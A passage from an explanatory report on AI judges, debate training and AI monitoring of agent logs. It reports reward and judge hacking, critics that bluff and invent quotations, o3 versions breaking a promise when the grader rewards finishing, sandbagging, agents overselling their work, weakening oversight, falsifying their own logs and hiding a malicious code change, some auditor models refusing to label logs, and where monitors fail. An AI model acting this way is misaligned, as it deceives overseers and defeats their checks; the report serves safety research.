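| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

So a model can state the majority's answer while still representing the premise of its own original answer. When the models faced one peer instead of three, they gave in at most 10% of the time, which is somewhat reassuring for two-model discussions.

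But a model can represent a premise without believing it. The model still has the question, so it may work out "Spain" again, as the results with hidden answers suggest. A low score also doesn't show that a model was persuaded. When Ni and Zou ordered models to state a wrong answer, without giving any argument for it, the scores fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.04 or less for the others.

Some evidence suggests that the premise can still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened the premise's signal inside the two Qwen models, the original answer came back in 41% and 19% of trials, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. Strengthening it had no effect in Gemma or Llama. In the first round of unscripted discussions, voting by what the models represented internally was no more accurate than voting by what they wrote.

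The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't have. The hidden-answer test has a more practical use. Qwen3.5-4B gave in far more often when it couldn't see its earlier answer, though Llama gave in less, so it is worth checking whether a discussion tool shows models their own first answers.

### Telling persuasion from conformity

A model's explanation for changing its mind is weak evidence of why it did. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 48.5–65.4% of the cases where the model went on to change its answer, its immediate answer was already the new one. Without peers, the figure was 12.6–35.4%. The written reasons often came after the decision, although the argument the model had just read may still have persuaded it. Peers' reasoning influenced the models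 more than peers' answers alone did.

Comparing several versions of the same discussion works better. Hao and colleagues asked five copies of GPT-4o to reconsider questions on which they had disagreed. Each copy did this under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasons. The table groups the changes of answer by the least information that produced them.

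| What it took for the model to change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but a request to reconsider | 1,923 | 37.8% | 23.5% | 38.7% |
| Other models' answers | 960 | 36.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% |
| Other models' reasons | 487 | 30.0% | 34.1% | 35.9% |

The first row covers 37% of all cases, which means many apparent concessions are just instability. The second row is the best sign of conformity, yet those changes corrected slightly more answers than they made wrong. The third row looks most like persuasion but had the worst results. Its cases may be harder, since it contains only those where the first two versions didn't change the model's answer, but plausible wrong reasons also persuade models. In a separate test on cases chosen because they were easy to sway, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when given no reasons and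 87.0% when given a plausible but false explanation.

Telling models to resist their peers doesn't solve the problem. When Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the models most likely to change their answers, it prevented both good and bad changes, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

When a model changes its answer, the more useful test is whether the discussion produced a reason that a person can check. If model 5 withdraws its warning because model 1 shows that the cited page is about a different drug, a person can look at the page. If model 5 writes only that the other models make a convincing case, its original warning has not been answered.

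### What to report after a concession

Discussion can also lose evidence. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of models reached the wrong judgment in 19.2% of cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts in front of it. That is another reason to keep the original answers. A disagreement report should also record who changed position, when, and what new evidence came up. For the drug question:

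> Before discussion, three models answered that the combination is safe, one that it is safe with monitoring, and one that it is unsafe, citing a drug reference. After two rounds, all five answered "safe". The model that had answered "unsafe" changed its answer without new evidence, and no one has checked the reference it cited.

Estimates of how much the models' agreement is worth should also use the vote from before the discussion. If the fifth model did have a good reason to change its answer, the report should give that reason and its source so that a pharmacist can check it.

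## Training models on a judge's verdicts

Developers also use a judge's verdicts to train models, by rewarding the answers that the judge approves. An error in the judge then does more harm than a single wrong verdict, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

### How a small error grows

When the judge is a model, researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, including those from model judges. They describe a widely used form of the training:

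1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge marks each answer 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark, then divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely.

Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, wrongly each time, and the judge accepts one answer by mistake. That answer scores (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.65. On an easy question where the judge accepts seven of the eight answers, each accepted answer scores only 0.38. Training therefore reinforces the wrong answer to the hard question seven times as strongly as a right answer to the easy question.

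Random errors do less harm. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones at random, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Training still favours right answers, but with a weaker signal. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

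The greater danger is a judge that makes the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, because the model can learn to include that feature. Suppose a judge accepts any answer about drugs that cites a reference, real or invented, but rejects all other wrong answers. If 2% of the model's wrong answers cite a reference at the start of training, the judge accepts 2% of them. Training rewards those answers, so the model cites references more often. Once 80% of its wrong answers cite one, the same judge accepts 80% of them.

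*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how wrong verdicts affect training by adding errors to a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. One version of the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, this version was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. The model then stopped improving, because almost all its answers earned the same reward.

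Other versions of the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model could put "Certainly" in front of sound working, but with "python" it learned to write code-like text and give an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse even when the checker's error rate is very low at the start, so a judge with a low error rate on a test set may still be unsafe to train on.

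*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes auditing the starting model as well as the judge, to see how often the model already produces each kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts. Chance also affects the outcome. In one study in the survey, five of ten training runs collapsed, although all ten used the same judge and differed only in their random seed.

### Measuring judge hacking

Judge hacking is when a model wins a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It can't be detected from the approval rate, because approval rises whether the model is getting better at the task or at fooling the judge.

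The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well the judge's verdicts track the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. TP is the number of right answers accepted, FN right answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and TN wrong answers rejected:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

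The table gives a made-up example with 100 answers before training and 100 after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 | 63 |
| Right answers rejected | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 | 28 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 21 | 7 |
| Approval rate | 72% | 91% |
| Model's accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 70% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The coefficient falls from 0.61 (1,260 / 2,058) before training to 0.28 (385 / 1,365) after it. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the model had improved by 19 points, when its accuracy had fallen by 5 points. The judge's accuracy of 70% may still look acceptable, but a judge that approved everything would score 65% on the same answers.

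### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could make the judge harder to exploit during training. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the test questions by itself. The model in training started with a slightly lower score but soon overtook the judge.

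The model wrote a solution as the solver, then read it and wrote a critique as the critic. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each exchange and averaged the verdicts to set the rewards, so if six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third version rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, while the other two used true answers only to measure results.

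| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. This gain was only 2 percentage points, based on three baseline runs and four runs with the critic. The statistical comparison treats repeated answers to one question as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

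After accuracy peaked in the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's Matthews coefficient fell. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference is the more important one because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. In the runs with a critic, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. A baseline with the same learning rate and amount of solver training would show how much the critic itself contributes.

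In the baseline, the solver also began to add comments that imitated the judge or an opponent, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Judge hacking may also carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training questions, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new questions than on the ones it had practised, and this gap in reward was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

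### Weaker judges and word limits

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solver then learned to exploit the judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With that extra round, the solver was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and one critique. The extra round gave no benefit with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already staying accurate without it.

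The arguments presented to the weaker judge were poor. The critic often bluffed, invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver replied with accusations, written in capital letters. The extra round still made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics.

All these results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs. The limit solves that problem but may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters.

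Training overrode instructions to be honest. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. Training also overrode a prompt that told the solver to give wrong answers, bringing its accuracy back to about the same peak as before.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, but it became fairly accurate when they trained it to label solutions itself. So it could often learn whether a solution was right without learning how to convince the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy, for the critic to learn from.

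### Why similar experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so judge hacking got worse. They point to several differences between the two experiments. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve and judge most of the questions at the start, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why its reasoning was restricted to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). The DeepMind experiment used harder questions and more capable models, and its training adjusted all of the model's parameters. If a critic has little to learn about finding real errors, it may gain more from learning to persuade.

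The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, since the DeepMind critic also hacked the judge when the critic had no word limit. A solver can improve while its judge gets worse because training compares answers to the same question. Suppose a critic's objections cut the share of right answers that the judge accepts from 90% to 40%, and the share of wrong ones from 30% to 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but they still get more reward on average than wrong ones, so the solver still learns to give them.

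Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this trade-off, including the chance that the critic will lie, because they keep only the solver's first answer once training ends. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But a critic trained this way would be a poor choice for telling a person what is wrong with an answer, for example when the answer claims that two drugs are safe together.

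In 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. The researchers then drew a few solutions at random and picked the one that a weaker judge rated highest. Drawing more solutions imitates more training, because it selects more strongly for whatever the judge rates highly.

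On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's rating alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge a critique removed this effect. On formal proofs, critiques also reduced judge hacking, but adding rebuttals lowered accuracy. On visual puzzles, picking by the judge's rating raised accuracy by about 20 points, even without a critic.

In the Arcadia Alignment study, using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a typical one made almost no difference to accuracy. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where early runs with a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. One explanation is that picking from 50 solutions can only find tricks the model already uses. Over many training steps, a solver can develop new tricks that work on most questions, and an untrained critic can't adapt to them. The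 Arcadia study also had only 28 main questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

### Models that side with their grader

A grader is any automated process, such as a model judge, that scores a model's answers during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether training can teach a model to pursue the grader's approval in general, beyond learning particular tricks. This is hard to test because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues what its developer intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

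Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

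| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it saw documents in which the grader rewarded finishing. Most of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded keeping the promise. The late version could therefore keep its promise, but mostly did so when it expected the grader to reward that.

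In tests of coding style, later versions also sided more often with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less. But the trend was clear on only two of the four main coding tests, and mixed on the others. The released o3 also had safety training, so these percentages don't describe the model that people used.

A model that has learned to seek a judge's approval could undermine attempts to fix the judge. Correcting a judge that favours invented citations would stop the model from using them, but the model might then look for whatever the corrected judge favours. Tests have a similar problem, because a model that expects a test to reward honesty may be honest only during the test.

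### What a debate safety case needs

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The argument depends on four claims.

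| Claim | What it requires | What the mathematics experiments offer |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to debate well | Evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | The DeepMind debaters seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training |
| Good debating leads to mostly correct answers | A way to defeat obfuscated arguments, and judges with limited steady error | A modest gain in accuracy, with word limits |
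| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate and training while the agent works | No test |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Evidence that a few bad actions can't cause serious harm | No test |

Showing that the debaters have stopped improving isn't enough to establish the first claim, because a model could deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a critic might always withhold a good objection to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call for guarantees against this but don't know how to obtain them.

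The second claim depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases. The DeepMind critic's success with long critiques reflects a systematic error in a model judge.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that never see the true answers, only verdicts on debates. It proves that some problems can be learned with at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but require at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts can be wrong. In ordinary learning from true answers, each wrong label adds only about one mistake. These are worst-case results, where the wrong verdicts can fall wherever they do most damage, so the proof doesn't contradict the expectation that random errors cancel out.

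The last claim depends partly on how many bad actions an agent takes between rounds of training. If it takes 1,000 actions and 1% are bad, it takes about 10 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that these could all be part of one plan, so the argument works only if sabotage would need clearly more than 10. They limit the sketch to an agent in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument.

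### What mathematics leaves open

Debate training would be most useful for questions without checkable answers, since a developer who had the true answers could train on them directly. But without true answers, nobody can calculate the Matthews coefficient or tell when accuracy starts to fall. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the true answers. That would catch errors that only the weaker judge makes, but not errors that both make.

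It is also unclear whether critics would help as much. A critic can point to a faulty line in a calculation, and the judge can check it. The judge may find it much harder to tell a merely persuasive objection from a sound one when the question is whether a patient should accept a small risk of side effects for faster pain relief. Buhl and colleagues add that some correct judgements, such as which research project is promising, may rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. In the *TASTE* tests described earlier, most models did no better than guessing, by the researchers' standard, when choosing between research proposals. Training on verdicts like those would give a model almost no sound signal to learn from, but would still reward answers that match any consistent bias in the judge.

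The mathematics test may, however, have been harder in one respect than some questions without checkable answers. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so after finding a fault the judge might still have had to solve the whole problem. A judge that only had to decide whether an argument contains a serious flaw could stop after finding one, which is closer to how debate is supposed to work.

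## Using models to report on other models' work

A reader can check a summary of five answers about two drugs against the originals in a few minutes, but an agent's log can run to thousands of pages.

Suppose an agent has to check 500 pairs of drugs against a drug reference. After 300 pairs, the reference stops loading. The agent fills in the other 200 from memory and reports "All 500 pairs checked." If the model that reads the log misses the switch to memory, people may rely on 200 answers that the agent never checked against the reference.

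False claims like this occur in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a model judge to study 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, where the agent made its work look more complete or better tested than it was. In 1.9%, the agent seriously weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission.

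### From logs to a report

AI companies use models, often called monitors, to read the transcripts of their internal agents after the work is done. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how the monitors flag suspicious activity and people then decide whether it is a concern. Turning a large set of logs into a report usually takes five steps, and each can add an error.

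1. **Split the logs** into parts short enough for a model to read. In the drug example, the loading failure and the final message may land in different parts, and neither looks wrong by itself. When several agents work together, the evidence may be spread over several logs.
2. **Flag the parts that matter.** The judge may dismiss the loading failure as a routine glitch, or flag so many harmless glitches that the real problem is hard to find.
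3. **Summarise the flagged parts.** "The agent invented 200 results" may become "The agent used another method for some pairs."
4. **Combine the summaries.** The synthesiser may drop a problem that only one summary mentions, or count a problem twice because two summaries mention it.
5. **Choose a sample for people to read.** If people read only what the models rated as important, they never see what the models overlooked.

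Small losses at each step compound. If each of the first four steps independently keeps 90% of the important events, only about 66% (0.9⁴) reach the final report.

### METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what an outside team learned about the break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

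The team had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Even if every transcript had only a million tokens, one person would need about 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of free credits, or about $300 per transcript.

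The analysing agents made twelve sweeps through the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every part, listed the relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team didn't have time to read much of the output from some sweeps.

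Wijk and colleagues caught several kinds of error:

- **Missing data.** An agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft chart, and the team didn't notice for some time.
- **Invented findings.** Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- **Charitable summaries.** GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.
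- **Missed tampering.** The first sweep for deception did not pick up that some agents had falsified small parts of their own logs. Later analysis found at least 96 transcripts where they had succeeded, about 7% of the total.

The malicious change also shows the limits of asking the same model twice. A second analysing agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

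Another reason GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice is that about 5% of the agents in the incident were running on it, so it was partly reporting on copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught it if it had.

### How the team checked the analysis

To check whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and had an analysing agent search for the transcript in which each was written. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for 6 more. The transcripts therefore covered nearly all of the agents, although many had short gaps.

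An earlier version of this check mattered more. The team first searched about 285 transcripts for the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found only 3. After further checks, OpenAI supplied the larger set. But when OpenAI repeated the search more carefully, it found 6 of the 15 in the original transcripts. The check correctly showed that most of the activity was missing, but it made the gap look larger than it was because a failed search looks the same as a missing transcript.

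The logs also didn't record when each action happened, so the team estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Most of these tests were easy because known times tend to cluster. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the team's estimates were off by at most a few minutes.

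In another case, a model sorted messages by purpose but often confused attempts to alter transcripts with attempts to trick the test's scoring system. Wijk and colleagues therefore merged the two categories and reported the results in less detail.

These checks worked best on facts with a definite answer, such as who wrote a message and when. Checking whether a summary described an agent's reasoning fairly was much harder. The team read some passages themselves, but the analysing agents had chosen most of them, and many made little sense without the surrounding text. Wijk and colleagues think a capable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also think that without AI, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

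### How much misconduct auditors catch

The METR team couldn't measure how much their analysing agents missed, because nobody knew the right answers. Measuring this requires logs that people have already labelled. METR's *MALT* (2025) provides 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, including 2,690 that people reviewed.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used this collection to test five models as auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They looked at two types of misconduct: reward hacking (cheating to get a better score on a task) and sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than the model can).

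| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless logs wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Misconduct caught by the best auditors | Nearly all | About 80% |

The false-alarm rate is the same in both columns because Hall and Thompson compared the auditors at that rate. OpenTools' news article about the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives more precise detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% on sandbagging.

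Sandbagging is probably harder to catch than reward hacking because it can leave no evidence in the finished work. An agent that cheats has to write the code that does it, while one that holds back may just submit a poor answer. When METR tested auditors on the same collection in 2025, access to the agent's written reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking.

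The sandbagging result may also be too optimistic. METR looked for natural cases of deliberate underperformance and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and then had another model remove mentions of the instructions from the reasoning. METR warns that the resulting examples are often obvious, and that some real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript.

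Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have fixed this, and Opus 5 did act as the judge in the study of 8,600 coding sessions. Anyone running such a system should record a refusal as an unread log, since counting it as "no misconduct found" would hide the fact that the model didn't assess it.

Training an auditor on examples doesn't reliably prepare it to detect new kinds of misbehaviour. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on 153,581 examples improved mainly at detecting misbehaviour similar to that in its training data.

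### Different models, different severity

A person with hundreds of flagged logs needs to know which to read first. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on this task, using 2,904 coding sessions where a model had inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions. Each of the 16 scored every session from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic).

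The table shows two of the sessions. In the first, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full process on live company data, making changes that were hard to reverse. In the second, an agent saved a website token in a shared file but correctly noted that tokens of this type are public anyway.

| Judge | Unauthorised run on live data | Public token in a file |
|---|---|---|
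| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a company sent every session scored 7 or higher to a person, it would send both sessions with GPT-5.5 as the judge, neither with Opus 4.8, and only the serious one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A threshold that works for one judge can therefore fail with another, so the company would need a new threshold if it changed judges.

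Averaging scores from different developers' models helps. The scores from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro average 6.0 for the first session and 3.7 for the second, so a threshold of 5 would separate the two sessions. Across the whole test, Apollo Research found that averaging different models' scores consistently worked better than running one model several times, which doesn't remove that model's usual harshness or leniency.

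Models from the same family added less. The scoring errors of pairs of Claude models correlated at up to 0.78. By the formula given earlier for correlated votes, two judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.76.

The reference scores came from a more elaborate system of models that knew which failure each session contained. Apollo Research adjusted that system until its scores matched the team's view in 99 of 100 cases. But a judge still did well in this test by agreeing with other models, which may make the same mistakes. The test is therefore better evidence that the judges differ than of which one is right.

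### Why most flags can be false

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, most of a judge's flags can be wrong, because harmless logs usually far outnumber those with misconduct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs include misconduct, and the judge catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless logs. It would flag 95 logs correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | Misconduct | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
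| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right, and checking them all at 15 minutes each would take a person nearly four weeks. If 2% of the logs contained misconduct, which is close to the rates for severe cases in real coding sessions, 28% of the flags would be right. According to OpenTools' article, Hall and Thompson's study had 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would make 40% of flags right.

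*AutoMonitor-Bench* found the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed cases in most of the monitors it covered. For example, if a monitor checked 100 cases of misconduct and 9,900 cases without it, a higher threshold that cut false alarms to 1% and detection to 70% would produce only 99 false flags, but the monitor would miss 30 cases of misconduct instead of 5.

A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its error rates matched the first judge's and its errors were independent, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 true flags and only 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. If it instead confirmed half of the false flags, only 27% would be right.

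Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but don't look suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. An estimate doesn't need every flag to be right, because known error rates allow a correction:

share with misconduct = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct. But when misconduct is rare, the result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. Someone who believed that rate was 4% instead of 5% would get 2.1%, about twice the true figure.

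### When to pass a case to a person

A review is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds what it costs:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the case contains a problem the models haven't dealt with, r is the chance that a reviewer would find and fix it, L is the loss from leaving it alone, and C is the resources the review would take.

Suppose a review costs $30, a reviewer fixes 80% of problems, and a missed problem costs $1,000. In the example above, a flagged log has a 16% chance of containing misconduct, so reviewing it prevents about $129 of harm on average, which is worth the $30. An unflagged log has a 0.05% chance (5 in 9,410), so reviewing it prevents only 43 cents of harm. But if a missed problem cost $100,000, reviewing an unflagged log would prevent about $43 of harm and would also be worthwhile.

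Nobody knows p exactly for a single case, but some signs suggest that it is high:

- **An unstable verdict.** The judge changes its answer when it reads the same log again. A cheaper version is to ask the judge to mark close calls, as the study of 8,600 coding sessions did for verdicts that would go either way about half the time. This relies on the judge to recognise its own uncertainty.
- **Split judges.** Scores of 2 and 7 for the same session are a reason to look at it, even if their average is below the threshold.
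- **An unresolved crux.** In the drug example, everything depends on whether the reference loaded for the last 200 pairs. A person may be able to settle that by looking at one line of the log.
- **Unsupported sentences.** A sentence-by-sentence check can't trace part of the summary to the log.

These signs don't measure L. A log that records the deletion of a customer database may deserve a human reader even if every judge labels it harmless, while a split verdict on a spelling correction can wait. Reviewers who can't handle every case should start with those where p × L is highest.

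### Random checks on agreed cases

None of these signs appears when all the judges confidently make the same mistake, so people also need to read some randomly chosen logs that no judge flagged.

A random sample is better at revealing common failures than rare ones. If people read 300 unflagged logs and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But in the example, 1% of the unflagged logs would be 94 cases, almost as many as the judge caught. The true number is 5, and a sample of 300 would have only about a 15% chance of including any of them. Where a single missed case could be disastrous, the sample should include more of the logs in which the agent had access to something dangerous or valuable.

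Random checks may also deter misconduct. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show that rare audits can deter it if the penalty is large. The developer sets an agent's training objective, so it can make the penalty larger than would be practical for a person. But this works only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agents can't learn in advance which cases people will check.

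The July incident did not reliably meet the first condition, because some agents had learned to falsify parts of their logs. Gans and Holden also warn that stronger auditing makes any remaining violations better hidden. So keeping a separate record that the agent can't reach is as important as choosing the sample at random.

### Why reviewers need the original text

In Apollo Research's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the unauthorised run on live data as "minor excessive agency", partly because the bug fix was correct and the run finished without errors. A person who read only that description would probably agree with the model's score of 2. Someone who also read the log would see that the agent's instructions covered only a bug fix and tests.

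Giving a reviewer the whole log isn't practical, but the METR team found that isolated passages were often impossible to interpret. Each claim in the report should therefore link to the supporting passage in the log, with enough surrounding text to follow what the agent was doing. The reviewer should also have the agent's original instructions, because many violations can be recognised only by comparing what the agent did with what it was allowed to do.

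For the randomly chosen cases, people may do better to read the log before the summary, so that a reassuring summary doesn't influence what they notice. If the log might be false, they also need a separate source. In the drug example, the reference's own access records would show whether the agent looked up 500 pairs or 300.
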